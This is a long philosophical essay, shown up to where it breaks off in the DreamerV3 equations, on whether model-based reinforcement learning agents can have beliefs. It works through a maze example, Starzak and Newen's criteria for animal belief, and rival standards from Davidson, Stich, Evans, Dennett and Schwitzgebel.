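# Can model-based reinforcement learning agents have beliefs?

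## What is being asked, and how model-based reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by receiving rewards. Model-based agents learn to predict the results of their actions and use those predictions to choose what to do. In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung suggests that some current or near-future model-based agents may handle information flexibly enough to have beliefs. He applies a standard that Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak proposed for animals. Roughly, a creature must be able to combine information freely and correct it when new evidence comes in.

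Dung asks because acting for a reason, as philosophers have traditionally understood it, requires beliefs, which are states that belong to the system, cause its behaviour, and are or represent its reasons. Dung says only that it is "conceivable" that such systems "might" qualify, and names no system that does. Dung mentions flexible combination and the handling of evidence, but not the internal structure that Newen and Starzak also require. Dung reports no experiment to support the claim, but holds that the conditions for belief can be studied empirically in AI systems.

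The suggestion is part of a larger account of agency, in which Dung scores systems on five dimensions: goal-directedness (seeking out some states of the world and maintaining them under disturbance), autonomy (starting activity unprompted and learning more than the designer built in), efficacy (changing the world without a human intermediary), planning, and intentionality (the capacity to act for reasons). Dung lists reinforcement learning agents as minimal examples of autonomy and planning, while the examples of intentionality are humans and, perhaps, intelligent animals. Having beliefs would bring a model-based agent closer to intentionality but would not be enough for it, because on Dung's view having a belief does not by itself make that belief the agent's own reason. The agent may also need to reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. Consciousness is not part of the definitions,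 but Dung leaves open whether an agent could in fact score high on every dimension without experiencing anything.

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) connect the question to moral status. They describe intentional agency as the pursuit of goals through beliefs, desires and intentions, and treat it as the lowest of three levels of agency that might make a system matter morally for its own sake, perhaps even without consciousness. At this level they rely more on desire than on belief, arguing that a being with desires plausibly does better when it gets what it wants. But their definition also requires states that represent how things are, so whether a system is an intentional agent still depends partly on whether it has beliefs.

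### Rewards, policies and values

In a reinforcement learning problem, an agent interacts with an environment. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a new state and a numerical reward follow. In artificial systems, a researcher decides what produces the reward, to convey what the agent should achieve. Haas contrasts this with animals, for which the source of rewards is much less clear, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. The agent usually does not know this function at first. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

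What the agent has to maximise is reward over the whole run, and later rewards usually count for less. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return from time $t$ as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, and it favours rewards that come soon. One can also read it as a risk of interruption: a discount of 0.9 suits an agent whose run has one chance in ten of ending at each step.

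The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy. The value of an action in a state, written $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. Value and reward can easily differ. In Haas's example of making coffee, grinding the beans is not rewarding in itself, but it has a high value because it is a necessary step towards drinking the coffee, which is rewarding.

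### A maze with food and water

Suppose an agent stands at a fork, S. Turning left takes it to L, and one step forward from there takes it to food, for a reward of 10. Turning right takes it to R, and one step forward from there takes it to water, for a reward of 4. The turns at the fork give no reward, the run ends at the food or the water, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Going forward from L is worth 10, since the reward comes at once. Turning left at S is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and turning right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The value of S is therefore 9 for an agent that always turns left, 3.6 for one that always turns right, and 6.3 for one that tosses a fair coin, so a state has a value only relative to a policy. The values also depend on the discount. At a discount of 0, the agent would have no reason to prefer either turn, because neither brings an immediate reward. At 0.9, if ten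 steps without reward came before the food instead of one, turning left would be worth about 3.5, slightly less than turning right for the water.

A model-free agent can arrive at 9 and 3.6 without ever predicting where a turn leads. The standard method is Q-learning. The agent keeps one number for each action in each state, its current estimate of that action's value, and corrects the number after every step. The correction follows the temporal-difference error, which Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, writes as

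$$R + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $Q(s,a)$ is the estimate for the action just taken, and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimate for the best action in the new state. The error is positive when things have turned out better than the old estimate implied.

Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and the agent corrects each one by the full error. On its first trip to the left, the step from S to L gives no reward and the estimate at L is still 0, so the error is 0 and the estimate for turning left stays at 0. The step from L to the food then produces an error of 10, which raises the estimate for going forward at L to 10. On the second trip, the error at the fork is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for turning left rises to 9. Two trips to the right raise the estimate for turning right to 3.6 in the same way. Credit for a reward thus moves back, one step per trip,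 to the earlier actions that led to it. Working agents usually correct by only a fraction of the error, since the same action may turn out differently each time. With corrections of half the error, the estimate for turning left is 0, 2.25, 4.5 and about 6.19 after the first four trips, and it continues to rise towards 9.

The agent uses L to look up the number there, but it doesn't record that the left turn led to L.

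A model-based agent keeps exactly that record. After one trip down each arm it has stored that left at S leads to L, that forward from L leads to food, that food pays 10, and the corresponding facts about the right arm. At the fork it runs the record forward: left, then L, then food, which gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9; right, then R, then water, which gives 3.6. The general rule behind the sum is Bellman's equation for the best policy,

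$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible next states, in proportion to their probability, when the outcome is uncertain. An agent with a model can apply the rule by searching ahead from where it stands, or it can compute the values for all the states in the model beforehand. As Murphy explains, the attraction for engineers is economy of experience. Model-free methods may need a great many interactions before they find a good policy, which is a problem when each interaction costs money or wears out a robot.

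| | Model-free agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | S, left: 9; S, right: 3.6; L, forward: 10; R, forward: 4 | S, left → L; S, right → R; L, forward → food; R, forward → water; food: 10; water: 4 |
| What it does at S | Compares 9 with 3.6 | Predicts where each turn leads, works out 9 and 3.6, and compares them |
| Trips it needs (full corrections) | Two down each arm | One down each arm |

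Both agents turn left, and an observer couldn't tell them apart while the maze stays the same. But the model-free agent's stored 9 combines the maze's layout and the food's value in a single number. It would also be 9 if the left turn gave an immediate reward of 9 and led nowhere. If the food spoils and the model-based agent finds out, it only has to change one entry (food: 0) to turn right on the next run. The model-free agent keeps turning left until further trips have lowered the 9 enough.

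Dung describes this contrast in the terms psychologists use for animals. In habitual control, an animal or machine learns the values of actions themselves. In goal-directed control, it separately represents how good outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and uses both to decide what to do. Dung matches habitual and goal-directed control only to particular forms of model-free and model-based learning, respectively. This restriction is sensible because many agents learn some mixture of a model, a policy and a set of values, so we can't tell from an algorithm's label which part produced a given action.

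An agent's skill also doesn't show whether it has a model. MuZero, a game-playing agent, learns a model of its game and plans with it, but the model-free agent DQN also reached human-level scores on Atari games. Butlin recounts that it did so by Q-learning, from only the pixels on the screen and the score. Good play is therefore poor evidence that an agent predicts anything. To find out, one has to examine what the agent stores, or change something and see how the agent responds.

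The rewards in the maze stand for things an animal could want. Niv, Joel and Dayan, in *A normative perspective on motivation*, treat motivation as a mapping from outcomes to utilities, meaning how much each outcome is worth to the animal at the time. A hungry animal might value food at 10 and water at 4, and a thirsty one might reverse the numbers, though the maze is the same. This reversal changes two entries in the model-based agent's table but none of the four arrows. The arrows look like informational states, whose function is to carry information about how things are, and the two numbers look like motivational states, whose function is to rank outcomes. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, make much the same distinction between belief-like representations of which states of the world are most probable and desire-like representations of which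 are most valuable.

The distinction is clearer in the table than it may be elsewhere. An agent that learns from experience that food gives a reward of 10 has also, in a sense, learned a fact about food. And the table keeps arrows and numbers apart because its designer gave them separate entries. A neural network that has learned the same maze may not store them separately.

### Two meanings of "belief"

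Dung asks about belief in the philosophical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines this, roughly, as the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. It need not involve conviction or reflection. People believe that they have heads, for example, but seldom think about it. Most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, which is a stance towards a proposition, the kind of thing a sentence expresses. Someone can believe or hope that there is food on the left, doubt it, or want it to be true. These are different attitudes towards the same proposition.

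On many accounts, these attitudes differ in what they do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. Without either state, her walk would not make sense. Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects. On their view, evidence typically produces and revises a belief, the belief guides action in ways that would satisfy the person's desires if it were true, and it serves as a premise in reasoning wherever it is relevant. On such views, a representation of a fact counts as a belief only if it is also ready for use in inference and in deliberation about means to an end, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its account of the language of thought.

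Reinforcement learning has a technical term, "belief state", that sounds like belief in the ordinary sense. In many problems, the agent cannot observe the full state of its environment. For example, a robot may see a door in a building with dozens of similar doors, so it cannot tell which one it is facing. Researchers call these problems partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. In the strict sense, the agent's belief state is a probability distribution over the environment's hidden states, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. It is written $b_t = p(w_t \mid h_t)$, where $w_t$ is the hidden state and $h_t$ is the history. Each new observation changes the distribution by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

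Suppose that in a variant of the maze, someone swaps the food and the water on half the runs, at random. At the fork, the agent smells food, and the smell comes from the correct side four times in five. Before it smells anything, its belief state gives each arrangement a probability of 0.5, and either turn is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) = 6.3. If the smell comes from the left, Bayes' rule raises the probability of food on the left to 0.8. Turning left is then worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4) = 7.92 and turning right 4.68. If an agent already knows how the environment works, its belief state contains everything from the past that the best policy needs. In most sizeable problems, though, nobody can compute the belief state exactly.

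The two notions are similar in some ways. Many philosophers hold that people have credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1, and some think that believing something is just having a high enough credence in it. A probability of 0.8 that food is on the left looks much like a credence, but it would take an argument to show that it is one. The definition of a belief state is not enough to show this, because it specifies what the numbers represent but not what the agent can do with them. For example, a device could compute the 0.8 by Bayes' rule and use it only to open a valve whenever the number exceeds 0.7. The device would have a belief state in the full statistical sense, but it would not use the number in any further inference or to pursue any other goal.

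The belief state can also leave out information that is a good candidate for a belief. In the original maze, the agent can see where it is, so its belief state is trivial and puts all the probability on one place. The information that left leads to L, and L to food, is a more promising candidate for a belief, but the belief state doesn't include it. The strict POMDP treatment takes the workings of the environment as known and treats only the current hidden state as uncertain. Researchers also extend the distribution to cover unknown workings, but this changes what the belief state includes, and whether the agent can use the information is still a separate question.

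Researchers also use the word more loosely than the strict definition allows. Murphy at one point applies "belief state" to whatever internal state an agent maintains about the world, which in the simplest case is a log of all its past observations and actions. In a bandit problem, where an agent must learn which of several slot machines pays best, the belief state can be a tally of wins and losses for each machine, added to a starting assumption. Few philosophers would call a log or a tally a belief just because researchers call it a "belief state".

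*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, uses "belief" for a line of text that the agent writes as it works through a problem, naming the answer or answers it still considers possible. When the line named several answers, the base model still committed to one in 3.2 to 69.1% of turns, depending on the test. Some of these commitments may have been guesses, and an agent can guess while unsure, so the figures do not show that the line had no influence. When the line named a single answer, the base model nearly always gave that answer. After training with the method the paper proposes, agents committed to an answer in only 0.1 to 10.0% of the turns where several were still open. The paper calls the line a belief both before and after training, even though training greatly changed how much the line influenced the agent's decision to answer.

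## Choosing a standard for belief

We can see everything that the two agents in the maze store, but whether the arrow from S to L is a belief depends on what a state must be like to count as one. Philosophers disagree about that, so more facts about the agents would not settle the question.

Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, developed the standard that Dung applies as a reply to an old argument: we may say that animals have beliefs only if we can say which beliefs they have; we cannot say which; so we may not say that they have any. Their reply rests on a minimal account of belief, meant to fit animals and infants as well as adults who can put their beliefs into words. They treat beliefs as real internal states, and not just as a handy way for observers to describe behaviour. On their account, a system has a belief if it meets three conditions:

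1. It has informational states that are sufficiently decoupled from its motivational states. It can combine them, to varying degrees, with other informational states and with different motivational states.
2. These states have at least a little structure. Typically, though not always, they have parts that stand for objects, properties or substances.
3. The system handles evidence in certain minimal ways. It is sensitive to new information, it can group or categorise information about the same object or the same type of situation, and it can adjust its states when new evidence comes in.

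The conditions overlap. An animal can hardly recombine information that has no parts, and it cannot collect new facts about an object unless it can recognise that object again. The third condition also requires memory, though Starzak and Newen leave open what kind.

### What decoupling means

The idea of decoupling comes from Kim Sterelny's book *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). Sterelny begins with very simple control systems and considers what evolution must add to produce something like a belief. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett 2015) goes through the steps. A cockroach runs when hair cells on its head register a gust of air, so one cue triggers one response. Sterelny calls this a detection system. Such a system needs little machinery, but other animals can easily exploit it. Some predators, for example, lure fireflies by copying the flashes that fireflies use to find mates.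 Where single cues mislead, evolution can favour animals that use several cues to track one feature of the world, which Sterelny calls robust tracking. Reed warblers judge whether an egg is a cuckoo's by its size, colour, shape and time of appearance, and by whether they have recently seen a cuckoo near the nest. Evolution can also give animals a wider range of responses, or "response breadth", so that an animal may flee from a predator, approach it, or carry on while keeping a closer watch.

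Sterelny uses the term "decoupled representations" for representations that combine robust tracking with response breadth. They track the world but don't have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. Starzak and Newen quote a description of beliefs as "relevant to many possible actions, but functionally specific to none".

Ruth Millikan calls the opposite case a pushmi-pullyu representation, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) introduces the idea with a grocery list, which can be used to direct what someone buys or to record what they have bought. If the list doesn't match the bag, the mistake is in the bag in the first case and in the list in the second. A pushmi-pullyu representation describes and directs at once. For example, when a hen calls her chicks to food, she tells them that it is there and directs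 them to come. The chicks probably come without first forming a belief about the food, recalling that they want to eat and working out what to do. Millikan insists that such a representation is more primitive than a belief or a desire, and not a combination of the two. An animal can use a purely descriptive state only if it also has goals and some way of reasoning from both to an action.

The model-free agent's stored value of 9 for turning left looks much like the hen's call. It varies with what is down the left arm, and at the fork the agent uses it only to decide whether to turn left. The model-based agent's arrow from S to L, by contrast, isn't a recommendation to do anything.

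Millikan's contrast may be harder to draw in theory than in these examples. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, then theories like Millikan's, which explain what a state represents by its biological function, imply that all representations are. Beliefs then couldn't be purely informational states. Starzak and Newen don't need such a theory, because they base their distinction on what an animal can do with the information, which is also easier to check in a machine.

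Sterelny's measure of decoupling, response breadth, has a more practical problem. Sterelny's example is a vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle and may then hide, prepare to fight or become more alert. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, points out that the monkey may instead be making finer distinctions, such as eagle close by and eagle far away, each with its own fixed response. Papineau would rather call a representation decoupled when it combines with different motivations to produce different behaviour. For example, an animal that sees a fruit tree will shelter under it when hot and climb it when hungry. Papineau also imagines a rat that, on hearing a bell, presses a lever if hungry and pulls a chain if thirsty. A rat that had only learned to link the bell to the lever would press it whether hungry or not. A frog's visual system seems to work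 more like this second rat, with separate pathways for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping threats.

*Decoupled Representation* (2005), a blog post on Sterelny's book, separates decoupling from response breadth in another way. An animal could choose among many responses using only immediate cues, or it could use a stored, general-purpose representation to make a simple yes-or-no choice. Christensen (2009), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, makes the most damaging criticism, that decoupling as Sterelny defines it is ubiquitous in multicellular animals and doesn't capture what is belief-like. Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny. Christensen's criticism applies less to Starzak and Newen's account, because their first condition explicitly mentions motivational states and their other two require more than decoupling.

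However, Papineau's test has a loophole that a machine could exploit. A programmer can give an agent readings of its own hunger and thirst along with its view of the maze. A model-free agent could then learn one response to "fork while hungry" and another to "fork while thirsty", as two separate habits. It would behave differently under different motivations without storing anything about where the turns lead. Its behaviour would reveal this only when it had to pursue a goal it had never trained for. Starzak and Newen therefore look for novel behaviour, not just varied behaviour.

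The test also assumes that the agent has motivational states. Ward (2026) argues that a goal-like state, too, counts as a representation only if it can contribute to an outcome independently of any particular behaviour, so a fixed urge to turn left would not qualify.

### How the conditions apply to animals

Starzak and Newen's clearest negative case is the piping plover. When a predator approaches on foot near its nest, the bird pretends to have a broken wing, leads the predator away and then flies off. The plover can learn, for example, that a particular person who has come near the nest without attacking it is harmless. But this learning only changes what triggers the display. Once the bird has identified a predator in these circumstances, the broken-wing act is its only response. Its representation of a predator is therefore still pushmi-pullyu, and neither sophisticated behaviour nor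 the ability to learn is enough for belief. An observer has to see whether the animal can use what it has learned to do something new.

Scrub jays do better. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs*, a news release about the account, describes Nicola Clayton's experiments with them. A hungry jay tends to eat the food it finds, and a jay that has had enough hides it, so jays use the same information for two purposes. They also remember what they hid, where and when. For some hours they go first to the worms, which they prefer, but after long enough for the worms to spoil, they go to the peanuts.

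Starzak and Newen's main example is rats in a maze with eight arms. The rats can distinguish morning, midday and evening, and can tell normal food from chocolate. They can learn that if they find normal food in arm 2 in the morning, there will be chocolate in arm 7 at midday. A sceptic could call this know-how, a routine they carry out without believing anything. Starzak and Newen reply that the rats' information has separate parts for the type of food, the place and the time, and that the rats can reorganise these parts quickly. For instance, the rats can learn new rules of the same form, or treat the maze as two independent systems of three arms each and ignore the other two. In other experiments, some rats found their way by landmarks while others followed a rigid routine, and the two methods depended on different parts of the brain.

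The reorganisation is the strongest part of this evidence, because a complicated habit could explain how a rat learns a single rule about arm 2 and arm 7, but not why it adapts so readily when the rules change. The example mainly shows that rats combine pieces of information. To show that the information is also separate from the rats' desires, researchers have to change those desires, for example by making a food less attractive after the rats have learned where to find it.

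Irene Pepperberg's grey parrot Alex illustrates structure, which for Starzak and Newen means that an animal can represent one object as having different properties and the same property as belonging to different objects. Alex could represent an object as red rather than one of four other colours, as round rather than one of three other shapes, and as wooden rather than one of two other materials. Five colours, four shapes and three materials make 60 possible combinations. A bird that represents each property separately needs only 12 representations to cover them all, while a bird that represented each kind of object as an unanalysed whole would need 60.

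Bees are harder to classify. A bee must learn how the sun moves across its local sky, and it stores the direction of a food source for many minutes before it dances to tell other bees. Starzak and Newen think "belief" can still adequately describe this, though bees use information less flexibly than rats or scrub jays. Millikan classes the dance as pushmi-pullyu. There is evidence that bees mark the food on an inner map, but Millikan would class the mark as pushmi-pullyu too if bees only ever use it to fly there and collect nectar.

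### Is flexibility the right sign?

Starzak and Newen answer three objections to their use of flexible behaviour as a sign of belief. One is that an animal could have beliefs without behaving flexibly. For example, a bird might remember where food is without acting on the memory immediately, yet be able to use the memory only for finding food. The memory would then be decoupled from immediate action but not flexible. Starzak and Newen reply that they only need flexibility to be sufficient for belief, not necessary. They add that these birds do have some flexibility, and that states with limited flexibility are common in animals and deserve the name "belief-like".

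If flexibility is sufficient for belief but not necessary, as the first reply holds, then testing a machine for flexibility can show that it has beliefs but not that it lacks them. Failing the test counts against belief only on the second reply, which treats flexibility as a measure of how belief-like a state is.

Another objection is that flexibility is not enough for belief. On Jerry Fodor's view, for example, beliefs have precise contents and a language-like format, and a flexible animal might have no such states. Starzak and Newen answer that much human action depends on vague, implicit beliefs, which people distort when they try to put them into words. They say we still call these states beliefs because they carry information, combine with other states and help us make sense of what people do. Having beliefs in words may be a special case of this more basic ability. The reply is convincing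 about how we ordinarily use the word "belief", but it won't persuade someone who thinks that only a language-like format could explain how beliefs combine so freely.

Starzak and Newen qualify the account in response to the charge of vagueness. Frogs, beavers, cats, crows and people are all somewhat flexible, and if a little flexibility were enough for belief, frogs would have beliefs by definition. Starzak and Newen accept that there is no sharp line. Decoupling and recombination come in degrees, and so does being belief-like. The degree can also vary within one animal. Vervets' representations of eagles, snakes and leopards are closely tied to particular ways of escaping, but vervets can use what they know about social relations in many different ways. Even human beliefs come with typical tendencies to act, so they think a belief with no ties to behaviour is probably a misleading ideal.

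This answer makes the account easier to apply but sets no threshold for "sufficiently" in the first condition. A verdict can also depend heavily on how finely one describes behaviour. Sterelny counts the vervets' hiding, preparing to fight and growing alert as several responses to an eagle, while Starzak and Newen treat the monkeys' escape responses as evidence of tight coupling. Two people could disagree about the same agent in the same way unless they first agree on what counts as a different behaviour.

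Peter Carruthers opposes the idea that beliefs can be only partly decoupled from motivation. In *On being Simple Minded*, he holds that a creature with a mind must have distinct belief states and desire states, and that these states must be discrete, structured, and have their effects because of their structure. He argues that even ants and bees meet these demanding conditions. A food-caching bird, for instance, can combine different goals with its mental map and act accordingly, without having to represent its own actions as causes. On Starzak and Newen's reading, Carruthers requires beliefs to be fully decoupled from motivation and attributes differences in flexibility between species to working memory. They find the suggestion about memory interesting and compatible with their view, but they think it more plausible that evolution separated information from motivation gradually than that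 every state is either fully coupled or fully decoupled.

That argument doesn't apply to the model-based agent's table, because its designer laid out the parts by hand. A trained neural network is more like an evolved brain, so partial separation is a real possibility in the network.

The dispute is not about whether mindedness comes in degrees, which Carruthers accepts in *Invertebrate Minds*. It is also not about degrees of confidence. Carruthers argues in *Belief and Knowledge* that when people seem to believe something to a degree, they have an ordinary belief that includes an estimate of likelihood. Whether or not that is right, confidence and decoupling can vary independently, as with the device that computes a probability only to open a valve.

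### Rival standards

Donald Davidson sets a much stricter standard than Starzak and Newen do. He argues that a belief gets its content from its place in a large pattern of other beliefs, most of them true. People who believe that a squirrel is in the tree also believe a great deal about squirrels and trees, and without this background it would be unclear what their belief was about. Davidson concludes that animals have no beliefs, because they lack this background. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also holds that a believer is a being whose behaviour someone could in principle interpret as linguistic, rational and expressive of beliefs and desires. An assessor who followed Davidson would therefore look for a machine that talks and question it widely about whatever it seemed to believe.

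The agent in the maze would immediately fail Davidson's standard, and its failure shows why his view is attractive. The model-based agent's table has six entries. We call one of its symbols "food", but nothing in the table makes that symbol about food rather than coins or a charging point. The agent has recorded only how to reach the location and that the reward there is 10.

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, agrees that content depends on a network of beliefs but concludes that we can say what someone believes only if their network is largely like ours. His example is Fido, a dog that sees his master bury a meaty bone and later digs at the spot. Fido knows nothing about what bones do in a body and can't tell a real bone from a good plastic one with the right flavour. This counts against saying that he believes there is a bone there, though that description seems natural. Even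 if psychologists listed every shape, texture and chemical that makes Fido react as he does to bones, the list would not be what he believes, since he knows no chemistry.

We ordinarily expect two things of a belief: that it interacts with perception, desires and other beliefs in the right way, and that we can say what it is a belief that. Stich notes that in some "organisms or automata" a state could meet the first expectation but not the second. Requiring content we can express would mean denying beliefs to people whose ideas are very foreign to ours, such as scientists of the distant future, but dropping the requirement would mean accepting beliefs that we can't call true or false. Stich argues that our everyday concept does not settle which to choose, and he doesn't infer that animals have no beliefs. An assessor who followed Stich would check for each feature separately and might have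 to report that a machine has states that work like beliefs, though nobody can say what it believes.

Starzak and Newen reply that ascriptions of belief are always approximate. For example, Davy comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother explains that he thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Her explanation is fine even if Davy has no idea where the teacher comes from. No two people have identical networks of belief either, so similarity must be enough. Carruthers adds that if Einstein had thoughts that nobody else was able to think, they were still thoughts.

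When Starzak and Newen explain how to get the content of animal beliefs approximately right, they rely on what animals share with us, such as basic ways of representing objects, space and number. A reinforcement learning agent may not share these, so an assessor has to find out what its states track in some other way. One option may be to examine those states directly, which is much easier in a machine than in a rat.

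Under Gareth Evans's "generality constraint" (1982), anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. For example, if you can think that the cup is red and that the door is open, you can also think that the door is red. Human thought fits this pattern, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls systematicity, and the pattern is easy to explain if thoughts consist of reusable parts. The parts need not be words, since a map that can show the river north of the mountain can normally also show the mountain north of the river.

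An assessor who followed Evans would list the things and properties that a machine represents, then check whether it can also represent combinations of them that it has never encountered. The result depends heavily on how strictly the assessor applies the constraint. *Varieties of the generality constraint* warns that arguments go wrong when writers don't specify which interpretation they mean. Carruthers (2012), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, argues that the well-motivated versions are compatible with invertebrates having concepts. Starzak and Newen's second condition resembles the constraint but is weaker, because it requires reusable parts without requiring every part to combine with every other.

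Daniel Dennett's standard is the easiest to meet. It relies on what he calls the intentional stance, which means treating a system as having beliefs and desires and predicting that it will act rationally given them. By this standard, a system has beliefs if its behaviour is hard to predict from its physics or design but follows patterns that the intentional stance captures fairly simply and accurately. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would qualify. This approach avoids speculation about hidden mechanisms and matches how people predict one another. An assessor would put a machine in many situations and see whether they could predict its behaviour better by attributing beliefs to it than by using knowledge of its program.

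The method may count too many systems as having beliefs. Carruthers objects that one can take the intentional stance towards even the most rigidly programmed behaviour. In the unchanged maze, attributing the belief that there is food on the left predicts both agents' behaviour perfectly, although only one has recorded where the food is. Starzak and Newen use the intentional stance only to find animals worth studying further.

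Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, also gives internal mechanisms no direct role. On this view, to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and reason in the ways typical of someone who believes it, much as being an extravert is being disposed to act and react in certain ways. Schwitzgebel imagines discovering that a friend behaves, feels and reasons like other people but has a very different internal architecture. We could say the friend has "schmeliefs" rather than beliefs, but then we would need a third word for what the friend shares with everyone else, and that third word would be the useful one. Some philosophers object that a scientific account of belief should describe the underlying architecture. Schwitzgebel answers that such an account would cover only human or mammalian belief.

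Since the relevant dispositions include conscious experiences, a machine without consciousness would at best be an in-between case of belief. For such machines Schwitzgebel introduces the term "belief*", which leaves out conscious experience. To test a nursing robot for belief*, an assessor would check whether it goes straight to the drawer where it left the pills. If someone has secretly moved them, the robot should still go to the old drawer first, and then ask about them, search or call for help, instead of offering the patient an empty hand. Schwitzgebel also lists signs of belief* in language models. A model should give the same answer consistently, use it where it is relevant, rarely contradict it, and keep to it unless new evidence comes up. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed their own standards for language models.

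Schwitzgebel would often run the same experiments as Starzak and Newen, but he could disagree with them about the results. Suppose a machine reacted appropriately across a wide range of situations because it had learned a vast number of separate habits. Schwitzgebel could credit it with belief*, but Starzak and Newen would not, because they require the behaviour to depend on internal states that carry information and combine with one another.

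### Four questions for an assessor

Starzak and Newen's standard has two advantages over its rivals for judging Dung's suggestion. It doesn't require language, so agents that act without speaking aren't excluded before anyone has tested them. It also concerns internal states as well as behaviour, so it can distinguish two agents that act alike. But adopting it is still a choice, and someone who shares Davidson's view of content will think that an agent could meet all three conditions and have no beliefs.

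Splitting the first condition into decoupling and recombination is useful in practice, because an agent could keep information separate from its motivations and still be unable to combine it in new ways. The university's news release also lists four criteria (information, flexible use, structure and recombination), but it omits the response to evidence. Including that response gives an assessor four questions. Each is a matter of degree and applies to one kind of information at a time, since an agent, like a vervet, may handle some kinds of information more flexibly than others.

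1. Decoupled: does the state carry information without also fixing what the agent does or how much it values the result? If the food in the maze spoils, the arrow from S to L should stay the same while the agent's choice changes.
2. Structured: does the state have parts that stand for places, objects or properties, and do the same parts recur in other states? In the model-based agent's table, L appears both as the place where a left turn leads and as the place from which one step forward leads to food. A single signal that meant "left is good" would have no such parts.
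3. Recombinable: can the agent use the information together with other information and goals that it has never had to combine before? An agent that has learned the maze while looking for food and water should be able to go to R when R itself becomes the goal, without first making more trips for practice.
4. Revisable: does the agent register new evidence, connect it with the right object or situation, and correct the state? If someone blocks the way from L to the food, the agent should change that entry after running into the obstacle and leave its information about the right arm alone.

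## Finding the states in an agent that could be beliefs

Each of the four questions is about a state. We could point to one in the maze because the designer gave the arrow from S to L its own entry in a table. Modern agents keep what they learn in neural networks, which turn input numbers into output numbers using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. No single weight stands for the left turn. Before testing such an agent, an assessor has to work out which of its parts could hold beliefs and when the agent uses them.

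Dung names no agent, so the assessor must also choose one. Papers from November 2026 still discuss the same small group of designs. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe some that plan with a learned model, such as TD-MPC2, MuZero and EfficientZero, and others that train on experience the model generates, such as the Dreamer family. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DreamerV3 as achieving state-of-the-art results on a wide range of benchmarks.

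On some tasks, systems built on language models now do as well as reinforcement learning agents or better. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex the source code of several standard test environments. The control programs it wrote matched or beat reinforcement learning methods, with far less experience of the environments. A team of agents built on Google's Gemini 4 has beaten Minecraft, the game in which the Dreamer agents became well known (*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, 2026). But Dung's suggestion is about model-based reinforcement learning, and Dreamer and MuZero represent its two main ways of using a model.

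### Dreamer

DreamerV3 consists of three neural networks that learn together: a world model that predicts the outcomes of actions, a critic that estimates how good the outcomes are, and an actor that picks the actions. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, report that it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Its world model has six parts:

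$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Sequence model:}\quad & h_t = f_\phi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{Encoder:}\quad & z_t \sim q_\phi(z_t \mid x_t, h_t)\\
\text{Dynamics predictor:}\quad & \hat{z}_t \sim p_\phi(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{Decoder:}\quad & \hat{x}_t \sim p_\phi(\hat{x}_t \mid s_t)\\
\text{Reward predictor:}\quad & \hat{r}_t \sim p_\phi(\hat{r}_t \mid s_t)\\
\text{Continue predictor:}\quad & \hat{c}_t \sim p_\phi(\hat{c}_t \mid s_t)
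\end{aligned}
$$

Here $t$ counts time steps, $x_t$ is what the agent senses (often an image), $a_t$ is its action, and $\phi$ is the world model's weights. A hat marks a prediction. The sign $\sim$ means that the program samples the item on the left from a probability distribution, which is $q_\phi$ for the encoder and $p_\phi$ for the predictors.

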